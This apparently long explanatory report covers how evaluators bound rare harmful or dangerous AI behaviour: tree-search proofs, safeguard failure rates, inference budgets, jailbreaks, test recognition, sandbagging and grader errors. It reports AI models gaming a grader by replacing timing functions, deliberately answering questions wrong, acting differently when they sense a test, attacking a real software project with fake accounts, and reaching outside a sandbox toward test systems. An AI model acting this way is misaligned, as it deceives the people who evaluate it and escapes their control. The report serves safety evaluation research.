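Nazeri and colleagues prove lower bounds on the rate of harmful answers by searching the tree of possible answers. They apply the harm test to partial answers and require that every continuation of a harmful partial answer also be harmful. When the search reaches a harmful partial answer, it adds that branch's probability to the total and goes no further along it. The counted branches don't overlap, so their total can't exceed the true rate.

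To decide where to look, the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction associated with harm, much like the directions that others use to steer a model. Each partial answer y then gets a score:

score(y) = P(y) × [b/length + Σ over layers of the similarity between y's activations and the harm direction]

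The constant b lets the search consider short partial answers that do not yet show any sign of harm. The search uses half of its budget to repeatedly extend the highest-scoring partial answer with each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens. It uses the other half to extend the most promising partial answers, adding only the most probable token at each step until the answer becomes harmful or reaches the length limit.

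The proof doesn't depend on the score. If the harm direction is badly wrong, the search finds less harm and the lower bound is weaker but still true. However, the program must drop each branch after counting it, or it could count the same answer twice. The published pseudocode omits this step from the second half of the search, presumably by oversight.

The table shows results for four requests. The researchers set the temperature to 1 and sampled only from the model's ten most probable tokens at each step. For comparison, they also used 1,000 tokens for ordinary answers and calculated 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

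| Request | Model | Harmful share of sampled answers | Interval from sampling | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, claiming a peaceful purpose | Phi-4 | 0 | 0 to 26% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Explosives, for a weapon | Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Robbery | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 2.4% to 21% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Breaking into a network | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

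For the two requests about explosives, the search found harmful answers where sampling had found none, which proved that such answers were possible. A developer could use these examples in further training. In one case the search found an odd opening token, "IAA", that led the model to give harmful answers. The token had a low probability but was regularly among the ten most likely.

The sampling upper bounds of 26% and 5.2% are loose because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few complete answers. Solving the formula for the number of answers gives about 12 for the 26% bound and about 69 for the 5.2% bound. With 10,000 harmless answers, the same formula would give an upper bound of 0.04%.

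The proven lower bounds may be even further from the truth. For the robbery request, sampling puts the rate above 2.4% with 95% confidence, while the proven bound is about six million times lower because the harmful outputs the search found account for only a tiny part of the rate. So the bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.2-3B is no reason to think the true rate is near one in a million.

### What the proof covers

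A bound holds only for the method of choosing tokens it was proved for. For the Phi-4 request, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 reduced the bound from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴. Restricting the model to its ten most likely tokens raises the probability of each of those ten, so an answer can be more probable with the restriction than without it. A lower bound for the restricted model might therefore be too high for the unrestricted one.

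The bound also depends on the harm test. For the explosives requests, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. This test would count a refusal that mentioned one of them as a danger and miss useful instructions that avoided all three names. A developer could reduce the measured rate to exactly zero by blocking the three names, but the model might remain nearly as dangerous.

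Testing partial answers doesn't work for some kinds of harm. For example, an answer might describe a fraud in detail and then explain how to recognise and report it. Someone reading only the first half might call it harmful, but the whole answer could be useful to a potential victim.

### Upper bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues obtained informative upper bounds for five full-sized open language models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their method requires the model's next-token probabilities and a deterministic test for harm. It covers one prompt at a time, at temperature 1, with answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens.

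The program always extends the most probable partial answer it has not yet settled. The researchers prove that no other order can settle everything above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. To save memory, the program discards unlikely tokens but adds their probability to the upper bound on harm, so the bound remains valid.

They tested each model on 300 prompts per task, all with added instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. The table converts their results into harm rates, which are so high because of those instructions. The last column counts the prompts for which they proved that the harm rate was at most 10%.

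| Task | Model | Runs of the model per prompt | Average bounds on the harm rate | Proved at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking email addresses (16 tokens) | Qwen3-4B | 16 | 48.3% to 48.7% | 147 of 300 |
| Leaking email addresses (16 tokens) | Llama-3.3-70B | 15 | 47.7% to 49.0% | 133 of 300 |
| Toxic text (32 tokens) | Qwen3-4B | 560 | 9% to 32% | 142 of 300 |
| Toxic text (32 tokens) | Qwen3-30B | 579 | 21% to 43% | 74 of 300 |
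| Toxic text (32 tokens) | Llama-3.3-70B | 511 | 76% to 98% | 1 of 300 |

The number of runs needed to bound a rare outcome tightly depends much less on the model's size than on the variety of its answers. An email address is short and the model usually gives one of a few answers, so the upper and lower bounds nearly meet after about 15 runs. A sentence can continue in many ways, so the bounds are still far apart after hundreds of runs.

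Refusals are the harder kind. In a separate test on toxic prompts, the researchers let a reasoning model write out its reasoning, then bounded the harm rate of the answer that followed. The reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 301 cases, but the researchers could prove that the harm rate was at most 10% in only one of them. The model could word its refusal in many ways, each too improbable for the program to follow.

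A rate of 10% is also far higher than one in a million. On a third task, about insecure code, the average gap between the two bounds for Qwen3-4B shrank slowly as the researchers allowed more runs.

| Runs of the model per prompt | Average gap between the bounds |
|---|---|
| 219 | 39% |
| 1,161 | 25% |
| 6,126 | 15% |

By a crude extrapolation of this trend, narrowing the gap to 10⁻⁶ would take something like 10²² runs for each prompt. Counting could establish a bound of 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence from three million answers of up to 32 tokens, all harmless, which would take fewer than 100 million runs. The tokens that the program discards also limit the upper bound. On the code and toxicity tasks, they held about 2% of the probability on average, so the average upper bound could not fall below 2% without different settings.

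Counting harmful answers in a sample is competitive with the program even at a harm rate of 10%. If 29 sampled answers in a row are harmless, the harm rate is at most 10% with 95% confidence. At 32 tokens each, those answers take 928 runs of the model. The program had a budget of 2,500 runs on the toxic prompts and still left 104 of the 300 undecided for Qwen3-4B, but its results are certain for the prompts it does settle.

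Wadhwa and colleagues also built their own version of the guided search by Nazeri and colleagues and gave it the same budget as their method. With Gemma-3-12B, it proved a harm rate above 10% for 20 of 50 toxic prompts, while their method did so for 47. This comparison favours a search that starts with the most probable answers, because harm above 10% is usually easy to find among them. For much rarer harm, the guided search might do better.

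A proof that 300 randomly chosen prompts were all harmless would not cover the untested prompts. By the rule of three, their harm rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

The server task is much further out of reach because an agent's tree also branches whenever a website or program responds. Nobody can look up the probabilities of those responses, so even complete access to the model would not be enough.

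### Exact answers about a simpler system

Proofs are easier for a system simpler than the original model, but someone must then connect the result to the system people will use. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most probable tokens at each step and calculate exact probabilities for the remaining tree. They applied this method to models with up to 7 billion parameters and continuations of two to ten tokens.

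In one test, Gross and colleagues calculated how often Llama 2-7B would continue "The player won because" with words that lean female. The calculation took about nine hours for five tokens, and the result was 0.0000. But at each step they kept only enough tokens to cover 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. After five steps, the continuations they dropped could hold as much as 67% of the total probability, or more if 15 tokens didn't reach 80% at some step. They put this probability into a separate category and didn't examine it. A valid upper bound for the full model would have to add all of it to the calculated result.

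Another option is to train a simpler model to imitate the language model. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this approach with a hidden Markov model, a much older kind of text model, for which a computer can calculate the exact probability that a text will satisfy certain rules. That probability is exact only for the imitation. If the imitation breaks a rule with probability 10⁻⁹, but the probability it gives a set of texts can differ from the original's by up to one percentage point, the upper bound on the original's chance of breaking the rule is still about 1%.

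A developer can also change the system so that a bound holds by design. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) does this for models that should keep to one subject. It adds a second model, the guide, which has learned only from text on that subject and never sees the user's prompt. The main model proposes an answer y, and the system accepts it only if the main model's probability for y is not too far above the guide's:

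ln[P(y)/G(y)] ≤ k × length of y

The system makes up to T attempts to find an acceptable answer, so its chance of giving any particular answer y is at most T × e^(k × length) × G(y), whatever the prompt. G(y) is the guide's probability of giving y, and k is a limit that the developer chooses.

Suppose k is 1, T is 5, and the guide assigns a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to a particular 20-token harmful answer. The system will then give that answer with a probability of at most 2.4 × 10⁻²¹, even if an attacker writes the prompt. This bound holds because the system enforces a limit on the ratio of two models' probabilities. Importance sampling would need a similar guarantee to give a true upper bound.

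But there may be a huge number of harmful answers. For the total probability of all harmful 20-token answers to be at most 10⁻⁶, their combined probability under the guide would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Proving that is the original problem, now for the guide. The guarantee also doesn't hold if someone runs the main model without the guide.

### Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards

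People also get very low estimates by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that reads the prompt, and adds a monitor that reads the answer. Each safeguard misses 1% of dangerous requests, and harm occurs only if all three miss the same one. If their failures are independent, all three miss one in a million dangerous requests.

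Without knowing how the failures are related, the developer can guarantee only 1%. All three can't fail together more often than any one of them fails, but the same 1% of requests might defeat all three. The exact formula is:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × P(third fails, given that both others failed)

If each of the last two factors is 50% instead of 1%, the result is 0.25%, or 2,500 in a million.

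If safeguards share even a small weakness, multiplying their failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they all fail together. Suppose one dangerous request in 1,000 uses a code that none of three safeguards can read, and each safeguard independently misses 0.9% of the other requests. Each safeguard will have a measured failure rate of about 1%, and multiplying the three rates gives one in a million. But all three will fail together on about one request in 1,000, which is a thousand times more often.

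Testing the safeguards in pairs helps only partly. If each pair fails together on one request in 10,000, as independence would predict, those could be the same requests for every pair. The guaranteed bound on all the safeguards failing together is then 10⁻⁴, not the 10⁻⁶ that full independence would give.

The developer could measure the factors in the formula directly, but this doesn't save any trials. Showing that the third safeguard misses at most 1% of the requests that defeat the other two takes about 300 such requests. If they turn up once in 10,000 attempts, the developer needs three million attempts to collect 300, as many as it takes to test the whole system by counting.

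Dependence has a very different effect when each safeguard protects against a different danger. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this arrangement for agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, with a care robot as their example. One layer checks the robot's plan against the user's intentions and the rules. Another checks that the robot may operate in its surroundings, and the last controls its movements to prevent collisions. The robot is safe only if all three layers work, so their failure rates add instead of multiplying.

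| Three layers that each fail 1% of the time | If failures are independent | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs if any layer fails | 2.97% | 3% |
| Harm occurs only if all layers fail | 0.0001% | 1% |

For the robot, Bensalem and colleagues assume that the layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, which are illustrative figures loosely based on published tests. With no assumption about dependence, the robot is safe at least 77% of the time. Assuming independence raises this only to 78.7%. The researchers suggest that the figure could be 85.7% if each layer also makes the next one's job easier by blocking bad plans.

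However, one of the paper's formulas is wrong. It is meant to give a better lower bound on safety by accounting for how often each pair of layers fails together, but its bound of 83.0% is higher than the exact figure of 82.6%, which the paper also calculates under the same assumptions. The formula leaves out the chance that all three layers fail at once.

That chance may be substantial if the layers use the same language model. Bensalem and colleagues warn that an adversarial prompt or an unfamiliar situation could then make several layers fail together. They suggest basing the collision controls on a model of the robot's motion that shares nothing with the language model, and using different language models for the other layers. Some dependence would still remain, because the leading models are trained on much of the same text and every layer processes the same plan. Quantifying that dependence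 is still an open problem.

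## Why the rate in a test can differ from the rate in use

Suppose an evaluator runs three million trials of the server task, sees no successes, and correctly concludes that the success rate is at most 10⁻⁶. This bound applies only to the agent, computing budget, task source and grader used in the test. After release, users will give the agent more time and better tools, and they will repeat whatever works. The agent may also have behaved differently because it recognised the test, and the grader may have missed some successes. Any of these could put the rate in use far above 10⁻⁶, and the confidence interval does not account for them.

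### Larger budgets and better tools

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a note in July 2026 that treats an agent's score as a function of expenditure in tokens, money or time. If the score levels off at a low expenditure, a test at one budget is enough. If it keeps rising, the result depends on how much the evaluator spent.

On some tasks, agents never succeed unless the token limit is very high. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models it tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even three million failed attempts at a limit of 20 million tokens would give no upper bound on the success rate for a user who allows 50 million.

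AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports a similar effect on a wider set of hacking tasks. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which is cheap for a single user, but three million such runs would cost an evaluator $30 million.

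McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the gains on other kinds of task in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The table compares results at each benchmark's usual budget with results at the largest budget they tried, averaged over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
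| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

So a larger budget doesn't always help much, but an average score that stays flat as the budget grows is weak evidence about rare successes. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each set of conditions. If a larger budget raised the success rate on an unsolved task from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, all five runs would almost certainly still fail, and the average score would stay the same. Having only five runs also makes gains hard to interpret. Five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, so a task that agents solved only at the larger budget may not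 have been nearly impossible at the smaller one.

Feedback also affects how much an agent gains from its budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. An agent attempting the server task can get this kind of feedback on its own by checking whether its copy is running.

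The clearest example in METR's note of a success rate rising from almost nothing is an older result from AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs. It solved close to 0% of problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The retries didn't make any single attempt better, but if a user's software retries automatically and checks the results, the whole batch is in effect one trial, with a success rate orders of magnitude higher than a single attempt's.

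Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a trial, a success rate of 10⁻⁶ means $10 million per success. If raising the budget to $60 a trial raised the success rate to 1 in 1,000, each success would cost $60,000. An evaluator who tested only the $10 trials would greatly overestimate what an attacker has to spend.

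Better prompts, tools and training can also raise the rate, and there is no single quantity to plot their effect against. In its March 2024 guidelines, METR says it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools could achieve. It asks evaluators to separate real failures, which have no obvious fix, from spurious ones, which a bug fix or a little training would remove. Refusals count as spurious. Evaluators should either fix a spurious failure and rerun the trial, or count it as a success.

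How refusals are counted can change a bound considerably. Suppose an agent fails all 3,000 trials, refusing to continue in 30 of them. Counting every trial as a failure gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate, while counting the refusals as successes gives about 1.4%. The higher figure is probably pessimistic, since many of those 30 trials would have failed anyway, but it holds even if further training removes the refusals. METR described its categories as reasoned guesses that nobody had yet tested by experiment.

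Some published rates are deliberately kept low. In May 2026 AISI said that its cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple agent software artificially lowered success rates on hacking tasks. It kept the cap because without it models succeeded too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they could handle. Keeping the cap makes sense for comparing models, but the resulting rates can't serve as upper bounds.

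### Users keep what works

A test usually treats attempts as random draws from some source of prompts or tasks, but real users notice what works and do it again. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses an unusual file format, which gives a 1% chance of success, and all other attempts fail. The average success rate is 10⁻⁶. If people hear about the format and one attempt in 100 now uses it, the average rises to 10⁻⁴ without any change to the model, and a million attempts produce about 100 successes instead of one.

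More generally, if a share s of attempts uses a method with success rate q, the overall rate is at least s × q. If a method works half the time, using it in two of every million attempts is enough to produce an overall rate of 10⁻⁶. Success rates differ greatly between rewordings of the same harmful request, which suggests that such methods are easy to find when refusal is what keeps the rate low.

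Experts can find universal jailbreaks, which are general ways past a model's safety rules, fairly quickly. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement of December 2025, testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is a large improvement, but several hours of work is still very little compared with a million random attempts, and one universal jailbreak can work for many different requests.

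The server task's success rate is low because the task is difficult, not because the model refuses, so people attempting it would more likely share a script or the name of a hosting company with weak checks. Selection can also lower the success rate in use, because a developer who sees a method spreading can block it. Developers can't do this for a model whose weights are already public.

Evaluators can bring a test closer to real use by replaying real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues did this with about 1.3 million anonymised conversations. They kept each conversation's history, had a new model rewrite the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For one model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at any data from its release. When a misbehaviour's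 frequency changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

Predicting the direction of a change is much easier than estimating a rate of one in a million. Even if one model had answered all 1.3 million conversations without misbehaving, the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The method also keeps the users' messages fixed, so it doesn't account for how users would have adapted to the new model's answers.

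An adversarial audit, in which the tester searches for failures, is closer to what a determined user does. But its results depend on the tester's access and resources. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI therefore doesn't treat such findings as evidence of how often the problems occur in use.

### Models that recognise a test

Current models often recognise that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports one of the highest figures. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Considering this may not change the model's behaviour, but if it does, it affects nearly every trial in the test.

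Running more trials can't correct a difference between the rate in a test and the rate in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies its input as a test, and otherwise misbehaves once in 10,000 times. If it classifies 96% of trials as tests, its rate in the test is 4% of 10⁻⁴, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. If it classifies only 10% of real use as a test, its rate there is 9 × 10⁻⁵, about 22 times as high. Running 100 times as many trials would cut the estimate's standard error by a factor of ten, but the estimate would still converge on 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the model classified every trial as a test, the evaluator would never see it misbehave, however many trials they ran.

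The evaluator could use only the trials in which the model showed no suspicion. With three million trials, that leaves 120,000, and if none of them contains misbehaviour, the upper bound is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶. But this requires detecting suspicion reliably, and models may recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online review, suggests that this has become more common partly because Anthropic accidentally trained two of its models on the content of their reasoning, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

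Anthropic also checks a model's internal activations for recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators found this recognition was connected to some choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without those estimates, nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured rate.

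It isn't obvious whether the rate in a test will be higher or lower than the rate in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI between a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and roughly similar cases from real use. All six models behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

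The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models passed 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

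There is also evidence that a model's recognition that it is being tested can hide bad behaviour. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «κλέβει» στα τεστ* reports that when researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to notice tests, it behaved worse in some cases. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test, newer models behaved better in replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement.

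A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. Models sometimes suspect a test in real use too, so misbehaviour that occurs only when a model suspects a test still adds to the rate in use.

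### Failing on purpose

None of this shows that models deliberately underperform on capability tests, a behaviour often called sandbagging. The 96% figure comes from alignment evaluations, and a model that recognises a capability test may still perform as well as it can.

There is limited evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being told to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, up to that point, AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. Liberal.gr describes a case from OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model deliberately got several chemistry questions wrong. It had first come across information that very high scores would not be made public, so it was reacting to a particular situation rather than showing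 a general habit. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats sandbagging as possible, either on a person's instructions or by the model's own choice.

Running many trials gives some protection against imperfect sandbagging. Suppose an agent could complete the server task 1% of the time but deliberately fails 99% of the trials it could have won. It would still succeed in one of every 10,000 trials, or about 300 times in three million. To lower the measured rate to 10⁻⁶, it would have to deliberately fail 99.99% of the trials it could have won. But if the agent always fails on purpose, more trials don't help.

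METR's guidelines suggest checking the test procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluator's prompting and training fail to bring out the hidden ability, a zero from the same procedure on another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Success is encouraging, but an ability hidden by artificial training may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons.

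### Mistakes by the grader

Let f be the grader's false-alarm rate, the chance that it marks a failed trial as a success, and let m be the share of real successes that it misses. The rate that the evaluator observes is:

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the true success rate p is 10⁻⁶ and the false-positive rate f is 10⁻³, a million trials contain about one real success and 1,000 false ones. The observed rate is about 10⁻³ whether the true rate is 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ or zero.

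False alarms at this level are realistic. METR found that OpenAI's o3 tried to game the scoring in about 1% to 2% of test cases, as reported in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one case, the model replaced the functions that measured its program's running time, so a slow program appeared fast. If one in ten such attempts fooled a grader, the false-alarm rate would be at least 10⁻³.

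Subtracting the false-alarm rate f from the observed rate doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator would have to know f very precisely. Measuring an f of 10⁻³ to within 10⁻⁶ takes about a billion trials that are known to be failures. It is much easier to have people review the trials that the grader marked as successes. In the example, that means reading about 1,000 transcripts out of a million.

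An upper bound on the success rate is too high if the grader counts failures as successes, and too low if it misses successes. If the grader misses a share m of successes at random, the evaluator can divide the bound by 1 − m, so missing half of them only doubles the bound. To estimate m, the evaluator could plant known successes, say 20, among the trials. If the grader catches all 20, it misses at most 14% of successes like these, at 95% confidence, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ rises to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

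However, the evaluator can only plant kinds of success that they have thought of. Suppose the grader checks whether a copy of the agent is running on a particular server, and once in 1,000 trials the agent installs its copy somewhere else. Three million trials would then contain about 3,000 successes, and the grader would report none of them. To find them, the evaluator would have to read the millions of trials marked as failures.

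A grader can also be suitable for one claim but not for another. AISI built an automatic monitor for cheating and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. Since the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI presents its counts as lower bounds. These counts can show that cheating happens, but a low count would be poor evidence that cheating is rare. In the same work, AISI had misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could solve it, and the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test systems. A grader that checked only for the task's answer would have recorded this as an ordinary failure.

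### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very low calculated rate also depends on the argument behind it being correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for catastrophic risks. Let X be the event in question, and let A mean that the argument for its probability is sound. The calculation gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is:

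P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an evaluator calculates a success rate of 10⁻⁶, is 99.9% confident in the argument, and thinks the rate would be about 10⁻² if the argument failed. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This total is 11 times the calculated rate, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A better calculation that gave 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶ would lower the total only to 10⁻⁵. The total is an average over two possibilities, so no one would measure it as a rate. There is a 99.9% probability that the calculation is right and a million attempts would produce about one success, and a 0.1% probability that it is mistaken and they would produce about 10,000.

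A confidence of 99.9% is fairly generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also cite a study that found errors, mostly small, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One analysis of a particle collider took about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

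Estimates for AI have the same weakness, and the mistaken formula of Bensalem and colleagues is an example. An argument that needs four assumptions, about the budget, the users, whether the model recognizes tests, and the grader, may be only 96% certain even if each assumption is 99% certain.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated probability is extremely low, a mistake is more likely to mean that the true rate is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value would be higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies their argument to court cases, mentions a physicist who spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. Believing such a figure requires believing that the chance of a flaw in the reasoning, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰.

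The rate assumed if the argument fails is the weakest part of this reasoning, and Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate. The table shows how much the assumed rate matters when the calculated rate is 10⁻⁶ and confidence in the argument is 99.9%.

| Success rate if the argument fails | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
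| 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

An evaluator can get almost any answer by choosing this number, so the choice needs a justification. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, describes a team that first put the risk of a collider disaster below one in 5,000. After a critic found problems in the analysis, the team revised the bound to one in 50,000, which made the collider look safer. Errors can also lead to underestimates. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers' model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

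The success rate to expect if a test is flawed is an average over different kinds of flaw, and the worst kind usually accounts for most of it. Suppose nine flaws in ten are small and leave the true rate near 10⁻⁶, while the tenth is a way to succeed that the test missed and that works 10% of the time. The average is then about 10⁻², almost all of it from the tenth flaw.

Very low probability estimates can be reliable, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge in the case of lotteries. A particular stranger's ticket is very unlikely to win even if someone has miscalculated the odds or rigged the draw. The server task is different because one overlooked method could make success common.

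Direct testing can help justify a lower assumed success rate for the case where the estimate is flawed. After 3,000 trials without a success, the evaluator could reasonably assume 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻² for that case, which lowers the overall probability from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. This works only if the flaw doesn't also affect the trials, as it would if the estimate and the trials relied on the same faulty grader.

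Some readers worried that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply doesn't apply to a capable agent, since there are plausible ways for it to succeed. They also accept that their own argument might be wrong. In their main example, they revise a report's calculated probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Someone who gives the argument for this revision only a 10% chance of being right should still settle on about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

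A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the problem if it can fail only for different reasons. With two independent arguments, each 99.9% certain, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the overall probability falls back to about 10⁻⁶. If the second argument fails one time in ten when the first does, the overall probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If both arguments share an unrecognised mistake, such as too small a budget, it stays at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

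## What a safety decision can rest on

Whether a success rate of 10⁻⁵ is low enough depends on how many times people will try and how large an overall chance of success the developer will tolerate. These two numbers determine how low the upper bound has to be, and changing one of them is sometimes easier than running more trials.

### From a tolerated risk to a required bound

Suppose a developer expects 10,000 harmful attempts at the server task in a year and will tolerate a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. For N independent attempts and a tolerated chance r, the highest acceptable success rate is:

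p = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/N)

When r is small, this is close to r/N, so p can be at most about 10⁻⁶. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs about three million trials with no successes. If safeguards cut the number of attempts to 100, the required bound rises to 10⁻⁴ and about 30,000 such trials are enough. At $5 a trial, the cost falls from $15 million to $150,000.

The cheaper test relies more on the forecast of attempts. The table shows the chance of at least one success when the true rate equals the bound.

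| Attempts in the year | Success rate 10⁻⁶ | Success rate 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |

A tenfold error in the number of attempts has the same effect as a tenfold error in the success rate. The most likely number of attempts can also be misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 100 attempts and a 10% chance of 100,000, perhaps because someone might publish a way around the safeguards. With a success rate of 10⁻⁴, the overall chance of a success is about 11%, nearly all of it from the less likely case. To keep the overall chance at 1%, the developer needs to bound the success rate at about 10⁻⁶, the same bound it would need if 10,000 attempts were certain.

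Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic's filters for conversations about biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. An internal setting had disabled the blocking and the logging of alerts. The gap covered about 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search these exchanges, and a manual review of suspicious ones found no clearly worrying misuse. But the company concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely to exist.

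If a filter that normally stops 99% of the 10,000 attempts failed for eleven months of the year, about 9,200 would get through instead of 100. If each of those had a 10⁻⁴ chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 60%.

The people who get past a working filter are probably more skilled than the people it stops. If their success rate is ten times the average, cutting the attempts from 10,000 to 100 reduces the expected number of successes by a factor of ten instead of 100.

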